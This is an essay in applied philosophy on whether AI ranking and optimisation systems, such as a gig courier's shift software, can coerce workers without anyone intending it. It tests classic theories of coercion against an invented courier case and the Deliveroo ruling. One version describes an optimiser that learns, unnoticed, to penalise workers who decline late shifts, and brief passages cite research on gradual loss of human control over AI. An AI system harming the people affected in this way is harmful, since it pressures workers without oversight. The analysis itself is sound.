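# Coercion by AI systems without anyone's intention

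## What does it mean to say that no one intended the coercion?

Coercion means getting someone to do or forgo something by leaving them no acceptable alternative, as when a robber demands "your money or your life". Most writing on the subject concerns people who deliberately pressure others, such as blackmailers, employers and police officers. Companies and public agencies now use AI systems to hand out work, rank staff, check benefit claims and answer questions. Such a system can leave a person with very few options even though nobody meant to pressure her. Philosophers disagree about whether to call that coercion. On an intent-based account, coercion requires an agent who aims to affect what the victim does. On a structural account, roles, rules, dependence and the lack of a way out can coerce or dominate people regardless of anyone's intentions.

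Part of the disagreement is about what "no one intended it" means. A manager can say it about a harsh rule he wrote himself, and an economist can say it about a labour market that nobody designed. These are very different claims, and a theory of coercion that explains the manager's rule may explain little about the labour market.

### Coercion, domination and disempowerment

Coercion can be physical, or it can work through the victim's own choice. Kiener's *Coercion* calls the second kind volitional, as when a robber threatens his victim's life so that she hands over her wallet herself. A ranking system doesn't physically move anyone, so if it coerces people, it does so through the choices it leaves open to them.

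The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion both as a technique that one agent uses on another and as a kind of reason why the other agent acts. A robbery involves both. When nobody intends the pressure, the victim still has her reason for giving way, but no one is using the technique. People also use the word more loosely, for advertising, family expectations and the need to earn a living. Kiener reports, however, that almost all theorists assume that only a person or group, not mere circumstances, can coerce.

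A person is dominated when they are subject to power they cannot check, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a landlord may be free to evict his tenant at a week's notice for any reason. He is friendly and has never done it, but she keeps her complaints about the boiler to herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives a starker example, a slaveholder who chooses to leave the people he enslaves alone but could start interfering tomorrow. Domination does not require the victim to give way, as most theorists think coercion does. Theorists disagree about whether domination requires a dominator.

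Disempowerment is a loss of the ability to steer one's own life or shared institutions, with or without pressure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe someone who wants to protect a forest from a building project but is short of time, so she asks an AI assistant to draft her public comment, and the comment fails to express her position. Nobody threatened her, and she would have faced no penalty for writing it herself. The example illustrates a narrower idea, "situational" disempowerment, which occurs when a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. She may still be able to write a better comment next time. Losing a skill is not enough for disempowerment either, since a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is still in charge of the voyage. Sharma and colleagues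 do argue that repeated instances of situational disempowerment compound, and at that point the narrower idea begins to overlap with the wider one.

### Intending, foreseeing and failing to notice

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if it is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and negligent if he should be aware of such a risk but is not. The Code uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely".

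Someone who could not have known falls outside all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John had no way of knowing what the button did, his ignorance seems to excuse him. If he threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill", most philosophers think he may be to blame for his ignorance, in which case it does not fully excuse him. So even when people truthfully say "we did not know", it remains open whether they could and should have found out.

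Intending an effect is harder to distinguish from foreseeing it. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* repeats, compares two bombers who cause the same number of civilian deaths. The terror bomber wants the deaths because they will break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber wants to destroy a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Only the terror bomber needs the deaths for his plan to work, so a rough test of whether someone intends an effect is whether their plan would fail without it. The tactical bomber is not cleared of responsibility just because he foresaw the deaths without intending them. The test is also not always conclusive, because some effects are so closely tied to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether the agent intended them.

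English law on murder draws the boundary in a different place from the American code. In the House of Lords case *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury. The Lords held that this blurred intention and recklessness, and they replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. They approved a stricter test under which, in effect, a result foreseen as virtually certain is intended. Lord Steyn added that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

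Ordinary speakers use "intentionally" even more loosely. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave each of 2,295 people in Germany one of two versions of a well-known story. In the first, a company chairman hears that a plan will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he cares only about profit, and the plan goes ahead. Of the half who read this version, 90.5% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, the plan helps the environment instead, and 92.5% of readers said that he did *not* help it intentionally, although his attitude to the environment is the same. A firm that knows about a harm and does not care about it can therefore be correct under the American code when it says it did not intend the harm, but most people would not believe it.

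### Four things the phrase can mean

"No one intended it" has at least four readings:

1. No one intended the harm.
2. No one intended the pressure.
3. No individual intended the pressure, but the organisation did.
4. No agent of any kind controlled the outcome.

Denying an intention to harm is the weakest of these, and it is compatible with textbook coercion. A robber would usually rather not shoot. Robert Nozick's influential 1969 essay listed conditions for coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the first as the coercer's aim of keeping the victim from choosing some action. None of the conditions requires the coercer to want the victim to suffer. A manager who says he never meant to hurt anyone has therefore not denied any intention that an intent-based account of coercion requires.

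Saying that no one intended to *press* goes further, because it means that no one aimed to apply pressure. Someone may still have foreseen the pressure, failed to notice it or had no way of knowing about it. The same difficulty arises with manipulation. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, but that in many cases of algorithmic curation on social media nobody can identify one.

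A company may intend coercion even if no one in it does. It can be a group agent, an organisation whose procedures give it aims and decisions of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Philip Pettit and Christian List, illustrates the idea with a classroom. The students could drive their professor out if they all chose to, but they are a mere collection of people until they organise to act on a shared intention. A firm is organised in that way from the start. Suppose one team sets a target for staffing unpopular hours, another builds software to meet it, and a committee approves the result from a page of summary figures. Perhaps nobody in the firm aims to pressure the workers, but the firm does, through its target and its approval. Lawyers are used to this idea, since "person" in the *Model Penal Code* includes a corporation where relevant.

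On the last reading, no one intends the coercion because no person, company or machine controls what happens. Research on AI risk describes large-scale examples of this lack of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of human control over AI as unintentional and "multi-agent", with no single agent as its cause. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and other shared systems even if no AI system pursues an openly hostile goal. Both works are about disempowerment, so applying them to coercion requires a further argument.

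This last reading, coercion without a coercer, is easy to apply too broadly because it requires pressure that nobody controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers warehouse and delivery workers under "algo-bosses", software that assigns workloads and cuts hours, as a possible case of mastery without a human master. But a company bought that software and can switch it off. The workers may well face pressure that nobody aims at, but that would be coercion without intent, since the company controls the system that produces it. An argument that coercion can be unintended therefore does not show that it can occur without a coercer.

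### The courier

Cases with the same figures can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. A courier earns 600 a week delivering meals and would like to decline two late shifts, which together pay 60. If she does, she will also get fewer of the shifts she wants, because the software that offers shifts gives lower priority to couriers who decline late work.

| What the courier does | Weekly earnings |
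|---|---|
| Works all her shifts, including the two late ones | 600 |
| Declines the two late shifts, with no ranking rule | 540 |
| Declines the two late shifts, with the ranking rule | 380 |
| Leaves for her best other job | 350 |

Declining the late shifts costs her 220, made up of 60 in pay for work she has not done and a penalty of 160 from the ranking rule. Her best other job pays 350, which limits how large the penalty can be, because above 190 she would earn less by staying and would do better to quit. At 160 she stays, and her best option is to work the late shifts.

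Whether the rule makes her worse off depends on the baseline, meaning the situation it is compared with. If she declines, she earns 380 after the penalty, which is 160 less than the 540 she would earn if she lost only the shifts she declined, but 30 more than the 350 she would earn elsewhere. The baseline may be what she could have expected or what the firm owes her, and these can differ. The table also does not show whether 380 is an acceptable alternative, since that depends on her rent, her debts and who relies on her.

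The rule could have come about in four ways.

1. A manager wrote it to fill the late shifts.
2. The firm wrote it to predict which couriers would turn up, so that it could plan its rotas. Analysts later noticed that it punished people for declining late work, and the firm kept it.
3. An optimiser, a program that adjusts its own settings to improve a number, had the task of reducing late deliveries. It learned that demoting couriers who decline late shifts brings the number down. No one noticed.
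4. The courier works through four firms, each of which adopted a mild rule without consulting the others. Staying at home on two evenings costs her 40 at each firm, which again makes 160, and she cannot escape one firm's rule by taking more work from another.

In version 1, the manager can truthfully say only that he did not intend the harm. He intended the pressure, because the late shifts would stay empty if staff could decline them without consequence. Version 2 is less clear. The rotas would work just as well without the penalty, which makes the penalty look like a side effect. But the firm may have kept the rule because the late shifts were now full, in which case the penalty has become a means of filling them. The firm's minutes might not record its reason. If the committee based its decision on a staffing target, the firm may also have had an aim that none of its members had.

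In version 3, the main question is whether anyone should have checked what happened to couriers who said no. The firm chose the optimiser's goal and could have checked, so it resembles John with the unread booklet more than John with an unmarked button. Whether the optimiser itself could count as aiming at something is a separate question. In version 4, each firm controls its own 40, and nobody controls the 160.

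Until November 2020, the food-delivery company Deliveroo used a very similar ranking rule to decide when its Italian riders could book shifts, as Purificato (2021) describes in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*. Riders were scored on reliability, which fell if they failed to log in for a booked shift, and on participation in the busiest hours, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Friday to Sunday. Those with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., while the others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m. and choose from the remaining shifts. The software treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who had simply not bothered, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna found that this was indirect discrimination.

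The court did not accept that the system was merely blind. One witness described two situations, an accident during consecutive shifts and a technical fault, in which the company could already step in to protect a rider's score. Not noticing was therefore a choice, since "when it wants, the platform can take off the blindfold", in the English wording that Social Europe printed. In *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Lomas quoted the company's reply that the judgment concerned an old, optional booking model it no longer used. The judge ruled on discrimination and did not need to decide whether the system coerced anyone.

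### What depends on the answer

The courier's payslip and her reason for working late are the same in all four versions. If coercion depends only on her options, either all four cases are coercion or none is. If it requires someone with an aim, some are coercion and others aren't, and the dividing line may fall between versions 1 and 2 or later.

Most obviously, the versions differ in who can be blamed. In version 1 it is a manager, and in version 2 it is a firm that knew. In version 3 it is at most someone who should have checked. Version 4 may leave a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although no one meets the usual conditions for it. Whether the rule coerced the courier also matters for her consent, because coercion can invalidate consent, as Kiener notes. If it did coerce her, the firm cannot defend the late shifts simply by pointing out that she agreed to them.

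The remedies also differ. Instructing the manager would fix version 1, but in version 3 the optimiser might learn a similar rule again unless the firm changes the optimiser's goal or limits the penalties it may impose. In version 4, a firm that repeals its rule gives the courier back 40 and may lose its late-evening trade to the other three firms, so a remedy would probably have to bind all four.

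Finally, whether coercion requires intent affects what an auditor should look for. If it does, the evidence would be in emails, design documents and the minutes of the meeting at which the firm kept the rule, and in version 3 those files would contain no such evidence. On a structural account, the auditor would instead examine the deployment structure: who sets the system's goal, who is subject to it, what penalties it triggers, and who can appeal or leave. She would compare 540 with 380, ask what the courier could earn elsewhere, and reach the same figures in each of the first three versions. In version 4, an audit of a single firm would find a penalty of 40.

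## Does coercion require a coercer who intends it?

Most philosophers who have written about coercion since the 1960s would say that it requires a coercer who intends it. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) sorts their theories into two groups. One identifies coercion by the pressure on the victim's will and the other by a certain use of power, but both treat it as something an agent does intentionally. Anderson treats writers such as Michel Foucault, who find coercion in the social order itself, as part of a different debate.

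Theories differ much more over what the coercer has to intend. He might have to intend that the victim give in, that her interests be set back, or only that refusing be worse for her. Which of these a theory requires can affect whether versions 2 and 3 of the courier case count as coercion. In version 2, a firm keeps a penalty it did not design as one. In version 3, an optimiser creates a penalty that nobody notices.

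### Nozick's conditions

In his 1969 essay, Robert Nozick started with conditions proposed by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and revised them in response to counterexamples, ending with seven. The table follows the paraphrase in the lecture handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) and applies each condition to version 1, where a manager writes the ranking rule in order to fill the late shifts.

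| Condition | In version 1 | Does it mention the coercer's aims? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The coercer knowingly threatens a consequence if the victim does a certain act | The manager announces that declining late shifts lowers a courier's rank | No, only his knowledge |
| 2. The consequence makes the act substantially less attractive | Declining leaves her 380 instead of 540 | No |
| 3. Part of the coercer's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes the act worse for her | He chose demotion to make declining costly | Yes |
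| 4. The victim does not do the act | She works the late shifts | No |
| 5. Part of her reason is to avoid the consequence | She wants to keep her rank | No |
| 6. She knows about the threat | She has read the rule | No |
| 7. Doing the act and suffering the consequence would leave her worse off than complying | 380 is less than 600 | No |

Some of these conditions are each meant to exclude one kind of case. Suppose a gunman shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and his target stops, thinking that a stranger has warned him about a loose rock overhead. The target does not know that anyone has threatened him, so the sixth condition is not met. The seventh excludes the case of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. That gives you a reason to stop talking, but if you carried on, you would lose only your listener.

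The third condition, the only one about aims, originally required the coercer to make his threat in order to get the victim to comply. Nozick weakened it because of an example that Garnett (2018) quotes in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*. Researchers hold people up at gunpoint to study how they react. They may kill anyone who resists, they must hand over any money they collect, and they do not care whether people resist or pay. A frightened man gives them his money. Surely they coerced him, although they were not trying to get him to pay. The handout adds a gunman who has bet that his victim will refuse, and who will shoot her if she does. She pays and he loses the bet, but he has still coerced her.

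So the best-known intent-based account does not require the coercer to want compliance or to wish for harm. The manager in version 1 meets the third condition because he chose demotion as something couriers would want to avoid, even if he hopes the rule never demotes anyone.

The words "part of" matter a lot in version 2. If the firm kept the rule even partly because the late shifts were now full, it meets the condition from then on. In version 3, nobody at the firm had a reason for the penalty, since nobody knew it existed. Whether the optimiser had a reason depends on what intention means for a machine.

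### Worse off than what?

Nozick also needed to distinguish threats from offers. A threat makes someone worse off if she refuses and an offer does not, so the difference depends on the baseline used for comparison. His best-known example concerns a slave whose owner beats him every morning. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if the slave does a certain thing. Compared with what the slave expects, the proposal is an improvement, so it is an offer. Compared with how the owner ought to treat him, it is a threat. When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one the victim prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

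Michael Gorr proposed letting the victim's preferences decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on this view, an electricity company would be coercing customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity.

The courier's case is ambiguous in the same way. After a year under the ranking rule, she expects to earn 380 if she declines. Measured against that expectation, the better shifts are a reward for working late, as the firm can claim. But if the firm had promised her that she could decline any shift without a penalty, it owes her the chance to earn 540, and the same rule is a threat. An automated rule runs every week for every courier, so couriers soon come to expect the penalty. If expectations set the baseline, a rule would therefore stop counting as a threat simply because it had been in force.

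Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* avoids this by using a moral baseline. His test has two parts:

- The proposer indicates that, if she refuses his demand, he will make her worse off than she ought to be. Often this means violating her rights.
- She has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Garnett illustrates the first part with two pharmacists, adapted from Wertheimer. A private pharmacist charges a customer $50, a fair price, for medicine he urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist demands $50 for medicine she is supposed to dispense for free. Both customers pay because they have little choice, but only the second pharmacist coerces, because only her customer has a right to the medicine without paying. The second part of the test excludes trivial threats, and it also requires a moral judgment. Someone threatened with a beating might have no choice but to sign a contract, but he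 would still have a choice if he were told to commit murder.

Wertheimer's test does not refer to the proposer's motives. A firm that tells its couriers that declining will lower their rank has arguably made a demand, whether it wrote the rule to fill shifts or to predict attendance. Version 2 can therefore pass Wertheimer's test at a stage when it would still fail Nozick's. The test is harder to apply to Version 3 because it still requires someone to make a proposal, and no one has told these couriers about a penalty. They have worked it out from the shifts they stopped getting.

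### Intention, control, power and will

Grant Lamond makes intention central to coercion, which he describes as a "proposal deliberately to impose a disadvantage on another". In his view, a coercive threat is distinctive in that the coercer proposes to do something *because* the victim does not want it. Applying this idea to rules gives a test close to the one that separated the two bombers. The manager's rule in version 1 would fail if couriers liked being demoted, but the forecasting rule in version 2 would still work.

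Joel Feinberg pays more attention to control. On his account, a coercer threatens an unwelcome consequence, gives some evidence that he means it, and has intervened in the victim's options so that she can no longer refuse without suffering the consequence. Feinberg measures the pressure by how bad the consequence seems to her, so the threat of a pat on the back can coerce someone with a dire fear of being patted.

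Feinberg does not always require control, however. Kiener cites Feinberg's example of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him. Feinberg counts the offer as coercive even if the millionaire had no control over her situation.

Anderson argues that Nozick's account leaves out power. In an earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and the Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he points out that a child with a toy water pistol could have all the beliefs and intentions that Nozick requires of a coercer. Under Anderson's own "enforcement approach", a coercer creates or exploits a large difference in power to constrain what another person can do, as police forces and mafias can. An economic threat counts as coercion only when one party, or a few acting together, can cut someone off from something crucial, such as housing, banking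 or employment.

This makes even version 1 doubtful as a case of coercion, although the manager's intention is clear. The firm can make the courier's week much worse, but it cannot stop her from taking the other job at 350. It could if the town had only one delivery company and no other work. Anderson also requires that the coercer intend to use this power to constrain people. He adds that an official who keeps to her institutional role does not coerce, though the state may coerce through her. By the same reasoning, if the manager in version 1 was only carrying out company policy, the firm would be the coercer.

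Garnett argues that the word "coercion" covers two ideas, a wrong that one person does to another and something bad in the victim's life. For the wrong he accepts an account based on rights, much like Wertheimer's. The bad is subjection to a foreign will, and in the case of threats and offers it has three conditions:

1. The victim acts because she believes it is her only way to avoid something sufficiently bad.
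2. Another person has successfully acted so as to get her to do it, by helping to create that situation or by making her believe in it.
3. His reasons for getting her to do it are not simply her own reasons for doing it.

The third condition excludes someone who gives you a painkiller because you are in pain. The first excludes a corrupt customs official who threatens to seize a rich traveller's tie unless he pays a $100 bribe. Replacing the tie would cost $110, and the traveller pays to save himself the trouble. The official has wronged him, but the traveller could easily have refused and was never subject to the official's will. The second condition requires intention, because the other person must have acted in order to get the victim to do what she did.

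### Six verdicts on the courier

The verdicts below apply these philosophers' accounts to the courier's case, which none of them discussed. Two assumptions help to isolate the effect of intention: her rent and food cost 400 a week, so neither 380 nor 350 is an acceptable income, and her contracts promise that she may decline any shift without a penalty.

| Account | 1. Manager fills shifts | 2. Firm keeps the rule | 3. Optimiser finds the rule | 4. Four firms |
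|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Yes | Only if it kept the rule partly to deter refusals | No | At most four small threats |
| Wertheimer | Yes | Yes, if announcing the rule makes a demand | Doubtful, as nobody makes a proposal | No single proposer |
| Lamond | Yes | Only if it kept the rule because couriers dislike demotion | No | At most four small threats |
| Feinberg | Yes | Yes, if announcing the rule is a threat | Doubtful, as nobody threatens | No one controls all her options |
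| Anderson | Only if the firm dominates local work | As in version 1, and only if it means to constrain | No | No, unless the firms collude |
| Garnett (the bad) | Yes | Only if it kept the rule to get couriers to work late | No | No, unless the firms form one agent |

In version 2, whether the firm coerces anyone depends on why it kept the rule, according to Nozick, Lamond and Garnett, but largely on what it announced, according to Wertheimer and Feinberg. Version 3 is at best a doubtful case of coercion on any of these accounts, partly because there is no intention and partly because there is no threat. These problems are separate. If the firm discovered the optimiser's rule and published it without comment, the lack of a threat would no longer be a problem, but the lack of an intention might be.

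Version 4 has no coercer for the whole 160 on any of these accounts. H. J. McCloskey, whom Stevens quotes in *Coercive Offers* (1988), wrote that coercion is power exercised by "a determinate person, persons or organisation(s)", and there is none here. Each firm can say that its own penalty is harmless, because that penalty alone would leave the courier with 500, which is enough to live on. But once three firms have adopted the rule she has 420, and the fourth penalty takes her to 380. Since the firms are interchangeable, she can answer each of them that she would manage without its penalty. Robert Hale, David Zimmerman and Joan McGregor, who give more weight to background conditions and bargaining power, might judge this version differently.

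### Threats, warnings and bad luck

The case for requiring intention rests on examples in which the victims have the same options and only some of them face a threat. In one of Nozick's, an employer announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. The handout separates four versions:

- He would rather stay open, but commits himself to closing in order to deter the vote. This is a threat.
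- He does not mind either way, and makes the announcement to deter the vote. This is also a threat.
- He really would prefer to close if the union won, and truthfully says so in order to deter the vote. This is disputed.
- He really would prefer to close, and says so only to inform the workers. This is a warning.

In every case, the workers stand to lose the same jobs and the employer controls the business, so neither fact separates the threats from the warning. The cases differ in why the employer would close. Nozick leans towards calling the disputed case a warning, because the employer did not decide to close in order to make a union vote less attractive.

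In version 2, suppose the firm would demote unreliable couriers for the sake of its forecasts, whatever effect this had on them, and it emails them about the rule in the hope that more of them will turn up. The firm is then in the same position as the employer in the disputed case. On Nozick's view, it has warned its couriers, not threatened them, even though it wrote the email to change their behaviour.

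Wertheimer might appeal to rights instead of intention and say that the first employer violates the workers' right to vote freely and the last one does not. But if the violation is closing the business *as a reprisal*, the description of the right already includes the employer's motive. By contrast, the courier's contract entitles her to decline without a penalty, and the firm breaks that promise whether it demotes her to deter refusals or to improve its forecasts. Intention therefore seems to matter most when the agent was otherwise free to bring about the consequence. If the consequence violates a right that can be stated without mentioning motives, the case for also requiring a particular motive is much weaker.

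A related argument is that we need intention to tell coercion from bad luck. Garnett observes that fallen trees, poor health and other people's innocent preferences all limit what someone can do. Not every such limit is coercion. A stranger subjects a walker to his will if he sabotages a bridge to make her change her route, but not if he warns her that the bridge is unsafe and she takes another route.

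But in a case in between, a driver cracks the bridge by taking an overloaded lorry across it, without a thought for anyone on foot. The walker's detour is then not just bad luck, because the driver caused it and could have avoided doing so. So the argument shows that coercion needs a responsible agent, which counts against version 4, but not that the agent must have aimed at the result. Admittedly, few people would call the driver a coercer, but he has no use for the walker's detour, whereas the firm in version 3 has a use for the courier's evenings.

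### Why being coerced is an affront

People resent a robber in a way they do not resent a storm, even if they lose more to the storm. Garnett explains this by arguing that the victim of coercion has to put another person's purposes before her own. He supports this with the case of a prisoner who has spent most of her life in jail and is terrified of leaving. During a riot, a fellow prisoner threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she does. She has far more options outside than she had in her cell, but the other prisoner has still coerced her. So what makes coercion bad cannot simply be that it leaves people with fewer options overall.

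Stephen White offers another explanation, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who makes a conditional threat makes the victim responsible for whether he carries it out, and often she should not have to bear that responsibility. A manager does this to a demoted courier by telling her that she knew the rule and chose to decline.

Both explanations fit deliberate threats well. But a person can live under someone else's will without his intending it, which is a difficulty for the intent-based account, and Garnett himself gives an example. A violent husband strikes out in rage when he doesn't get his way, and his wife feels that she has no choice but to cater to his wishes. He may be so self-absorbed that he never notices the effect. In that case, Garnett writes in a footnote, he does not *subject* her to his will, but she is subject to it. Garnett regards this as a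 significant form of unfreedom, and it requires only some explanatory connection between what she is forced to do and what her husband wants. Garnett reserves the word "coercion" for the intentional form.

Version 3 fits the footnote closely. The firm wants fewer late deliveries, and the courier works late because of that wish, although it affects her through the optimiser and nobody at the firm has noticed. If the affront is having to organise one's life around another's wishes, she has grounds to feel it. The remaining disagreement is then largely about whether to call this relation "coercion" or something else. In version 4 the relation is much weaker, since her evenings depend on the separate wishes of four firms, and no single firm's wish would have been enough to take them from her.

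One objection to Lamond's account is that deliberately disadvantaging someone doesn't always call for special justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that seating a social rival between two bores at a dinner party isn't nice, but hardly needs a special moral justification. This example shows that an intention to disadvantage is not enough to make an act wrong, but leaves open whether coercion can occur without that intention.

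The second objection, about bluffing, is more relevant to the question. A robber with an empty gun does not intend to shoot anyone, but he still coerces his victim. So the coercer need not intend to impose the disadvantage. At most, he must intend the pressure that comes from proposing it. Lamond's wording allows for this because it refers to a *proposal*. The bluffing case also implies that, in an account of coercion, whether the firm coerced its couriers should not depend on whether it wanted them to lose shifts.

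### Can carelessness take the place of intention?

Michael Klenk has proposed a substitute for intention in manipulation, where it can be just as hard to find. He argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether his method shows them any reasons for it. For example, a designer might test ten notifications and keep whichever brings the most people back to an app, with no wish to deceive them or get around their judgment. On Klenk's view he can still manipulate them, because he chose the notification for its effect and did not care whether it gave them a good reason to return.

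On Klenk's proposal, a manipulator does not have to intend anything underhand, but he must still aim at some effect on the other person. The equivalent for coercion would be an agent who aims to get someone to do something without caring whether his method leaves her an acceptable alternative.

That description is too broad. A shopkeeper who advertises a badly paid job wants someone to take it and may not care whether applicants have other options, but if they have none, he did not cause that. The description should also require that the coercer's own method removes the acceptable alternative. The ranking rule meets this requirement because it reduces an income of 540, which the courier could live on, to 380.

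With that restriction, version 2 qualifies if the firm wanted the late shifts covered, and we don't need to know its private reasons. The firm went ahead with the rule knowing what it did to people who declined, which is worse than carelessness. Version 3 is less certain because the firm was trying to lower a number, not to get the courier to do anything. The optimiser might have lowered that number by shortening routes.

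Garnett leaves a similar question open. A mafia boss demands his money by Friday, not caring how the victim gets it, and she can get it only by pawning a prized guitar. The boss clearly coerces her into paying. Whether he also coerces her into pawning the guitar depends on whether his will extends to whatever his demand turns out to require. If it does, a firm's instruction to an optimiser might likewise extend to whatever the optimiser finds. However, the boss made his demand to the victim, whereas the firm instructed only a piece of software.

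Coercion also differs from manipulation because its victim has to know about the penalty for refusing, while manipulation often works best when the victim notices nothing. A courier who has never heard of the penalty cannot be working late to avoid it, so in version 3 the pressure starts only once couriers have worked out the rule for themselves. Even then, an account that requires a communicated threat, as Nozick's does, will exclude the case, however careless the firm has been. If it is enough that the courier knows the penalty for refusing and that the firm's own system imposes it, the firm's carelessness can take the place of an intention to pressure her.

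## Can economic and social conditions coerce by themselves?

In version 4 of the courier case, four firms each take 40 from a courier who declines late work. Under an account that requires a coercer, nobody counts as imposing the total loss of 160. Some writers think this is a fault in such accounts. They argue that people who own little accept bad terms because of the position that property, law and markets put them in, and that this pressure can be as hard to resist as a threat. Their arguments differ a good deal. Most don't require an intention to pressure anyone, but few leave out agents altogether.

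### Hale on property and hunger

The classic argument comes from Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) reviews a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise leave the economy mostly alone. Hale replied that a government that protects property is already compelling people. It keeps non-owners from touching a thing, even peacefully, and lets the owner lift that ban on whatever terms he likes.

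Hale then considers a man with no money. No law forbids eating in general, but all the food in the community belongs to someone, and the man may not take it without the owner's consent. He can't grow his own because the land has owners too. He could make goods to sell, but the owners of the machinery will let him use it only if he works for them, so he needs an employer in order to eat. "It is the law that coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation", Hale concludes, unless the man can produce food himself. Hale sees the same pressure when someone buys a bag of peanuts for five cents. The buyer also pays to escape a legal ban on taking what he wants, but he has much less to lose by refusing.

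Hale says that workers also coerce their employer when he raises wages because he fears they will withhold their labour. He contrasts this employer with a slaveholder who feeds the people he enslaves because they would otherwise work badly. The slaveholder is not yielding to anyone's will, so if anything coerces him it is only "the facts of nature". For Hale, then, coercion between people still connects one person's will with another person's conduct, through means that the law supplies.

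Hale did not think that motives determine whether an act is coercive. He noted that people usually speak of a threat when someone would do a thing only to extract payment, but not when he would do it anyway for his own good. Nozick later separated threats from warnings similarly. Hale suspected that people draw this line according to whose conduct they already think justified. He made a similar complaint about defining coercion by moral duties, as Wertheimer's test does. If we call pressure coercive because it is wrong, we cannot then use its coerciveness to explain why it is wrong. He therefore insisted that calling an act coercive did not mean condemning it.

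The courier example didn't explain why she needs 400 a week. On his argument, she needs it because her landlord and the local shops can lawfully turn her away if she doesn't pay. The delivery firms did not cause this, but if she could eat and keep her flat without money, a penalty of 160 would do little more than make her somewhat less comfortable.

### Who closed off the alternatives?

Hale treats all ownership alike. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, focuses more on why the worker has no better option. He rejects Nozick's view that a worker's choice between a badly paid job and starvation is not coerced as long as the capitalists act within their rights.

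In Zimmerman's best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, an employer offers a destitute islander a wage just high enough to keep her alive. The offer improves her present situation, but the employer has also been stopping people from building boats. Zimmerman compares the wage with what she could have had without that interference, such as a better life on the mainland, and by that comparison the offer is coercive. If the employer had done nothing to keep her on the island, a miserly wage might still be exploitative, but Zimmerman would not call it coercion.

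Anderson's encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* quotes the general version, in which there must be a feasible alternative that workers would strongly prefer to their actual situation, and capitalists must be preventing them from having it. Neither condition requires capitalists to intend this. An employer who fenced off the whole shore to store timber, without thinking about boats, would also seem to meet both conditions.

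The encyclopedia suggests that the ban on boats coerces the islander, and that the employer's offer merely takes advantage of the ban. That is partly a dispute about words. Lawrence Alexander's objection, which Anderson's entry reports, is more serious. Capitalists could always give their capital away, and workers would presumably prefer that. If refusing counts as preventing workers from having the alternative they prefer, practically every wage offer is coercive. Zimmerman therefore needs to distinguish closing off an alternative from failing to provide one. The distinction seems easy to draw on the island, because the islander could have left in a boat without any gift from the employer. It is much harder to draw in an economy where nearly every alternative depends on someone else's property.

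In version 4, the four delivery firms' rules have closed off couriers' chance to decline late work and still earn 540, which was feasible before. No firm makes its couriers promise not to ride for its rivals, which would close off alternatives in a fairly clear sense. If "capitalists" means the four firms together, they meet Zimmerman's conditions, although each firm on its own has removed only 40.

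Joan McGregor thinks it does not matter who stranded the islander. Her *Bargaining Advantages and Coercion in the Market* treats coercion in a market as the exercise of superior bargaining power. In the encyclopedia's summary, the weaker party must depend on the stronger one, for instance because she has nobody else to deal with, and the stronger party must have influence over whether she suffers some serious evil, such as losing her health or security. The stronger party coerces her if he then decides to take advantage of this.

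The only employer in a poor town could easily meet these conditions, but version 4 is different. Suppose the courier earns 150 through each of the four firms. If one dropped her, she would still make 450, which covers the 400 she needs. So she depends on the four together without depending on any one of them. McGregor's account also still requires some intention, because the stronger party has to decide to use his advantage. In version 3, nobody at the firm decides anything about the penalty.

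### Forced, but by whom?

G. A. Cohen observes in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* that nobody in a modern capitalist state, unlike in a slave state, has a legal duty to work for anyone else. Most people can refuse any particular employer, but they cannot live without working for someone. A history of market transactions has left them "forced to work for some or other person or group".

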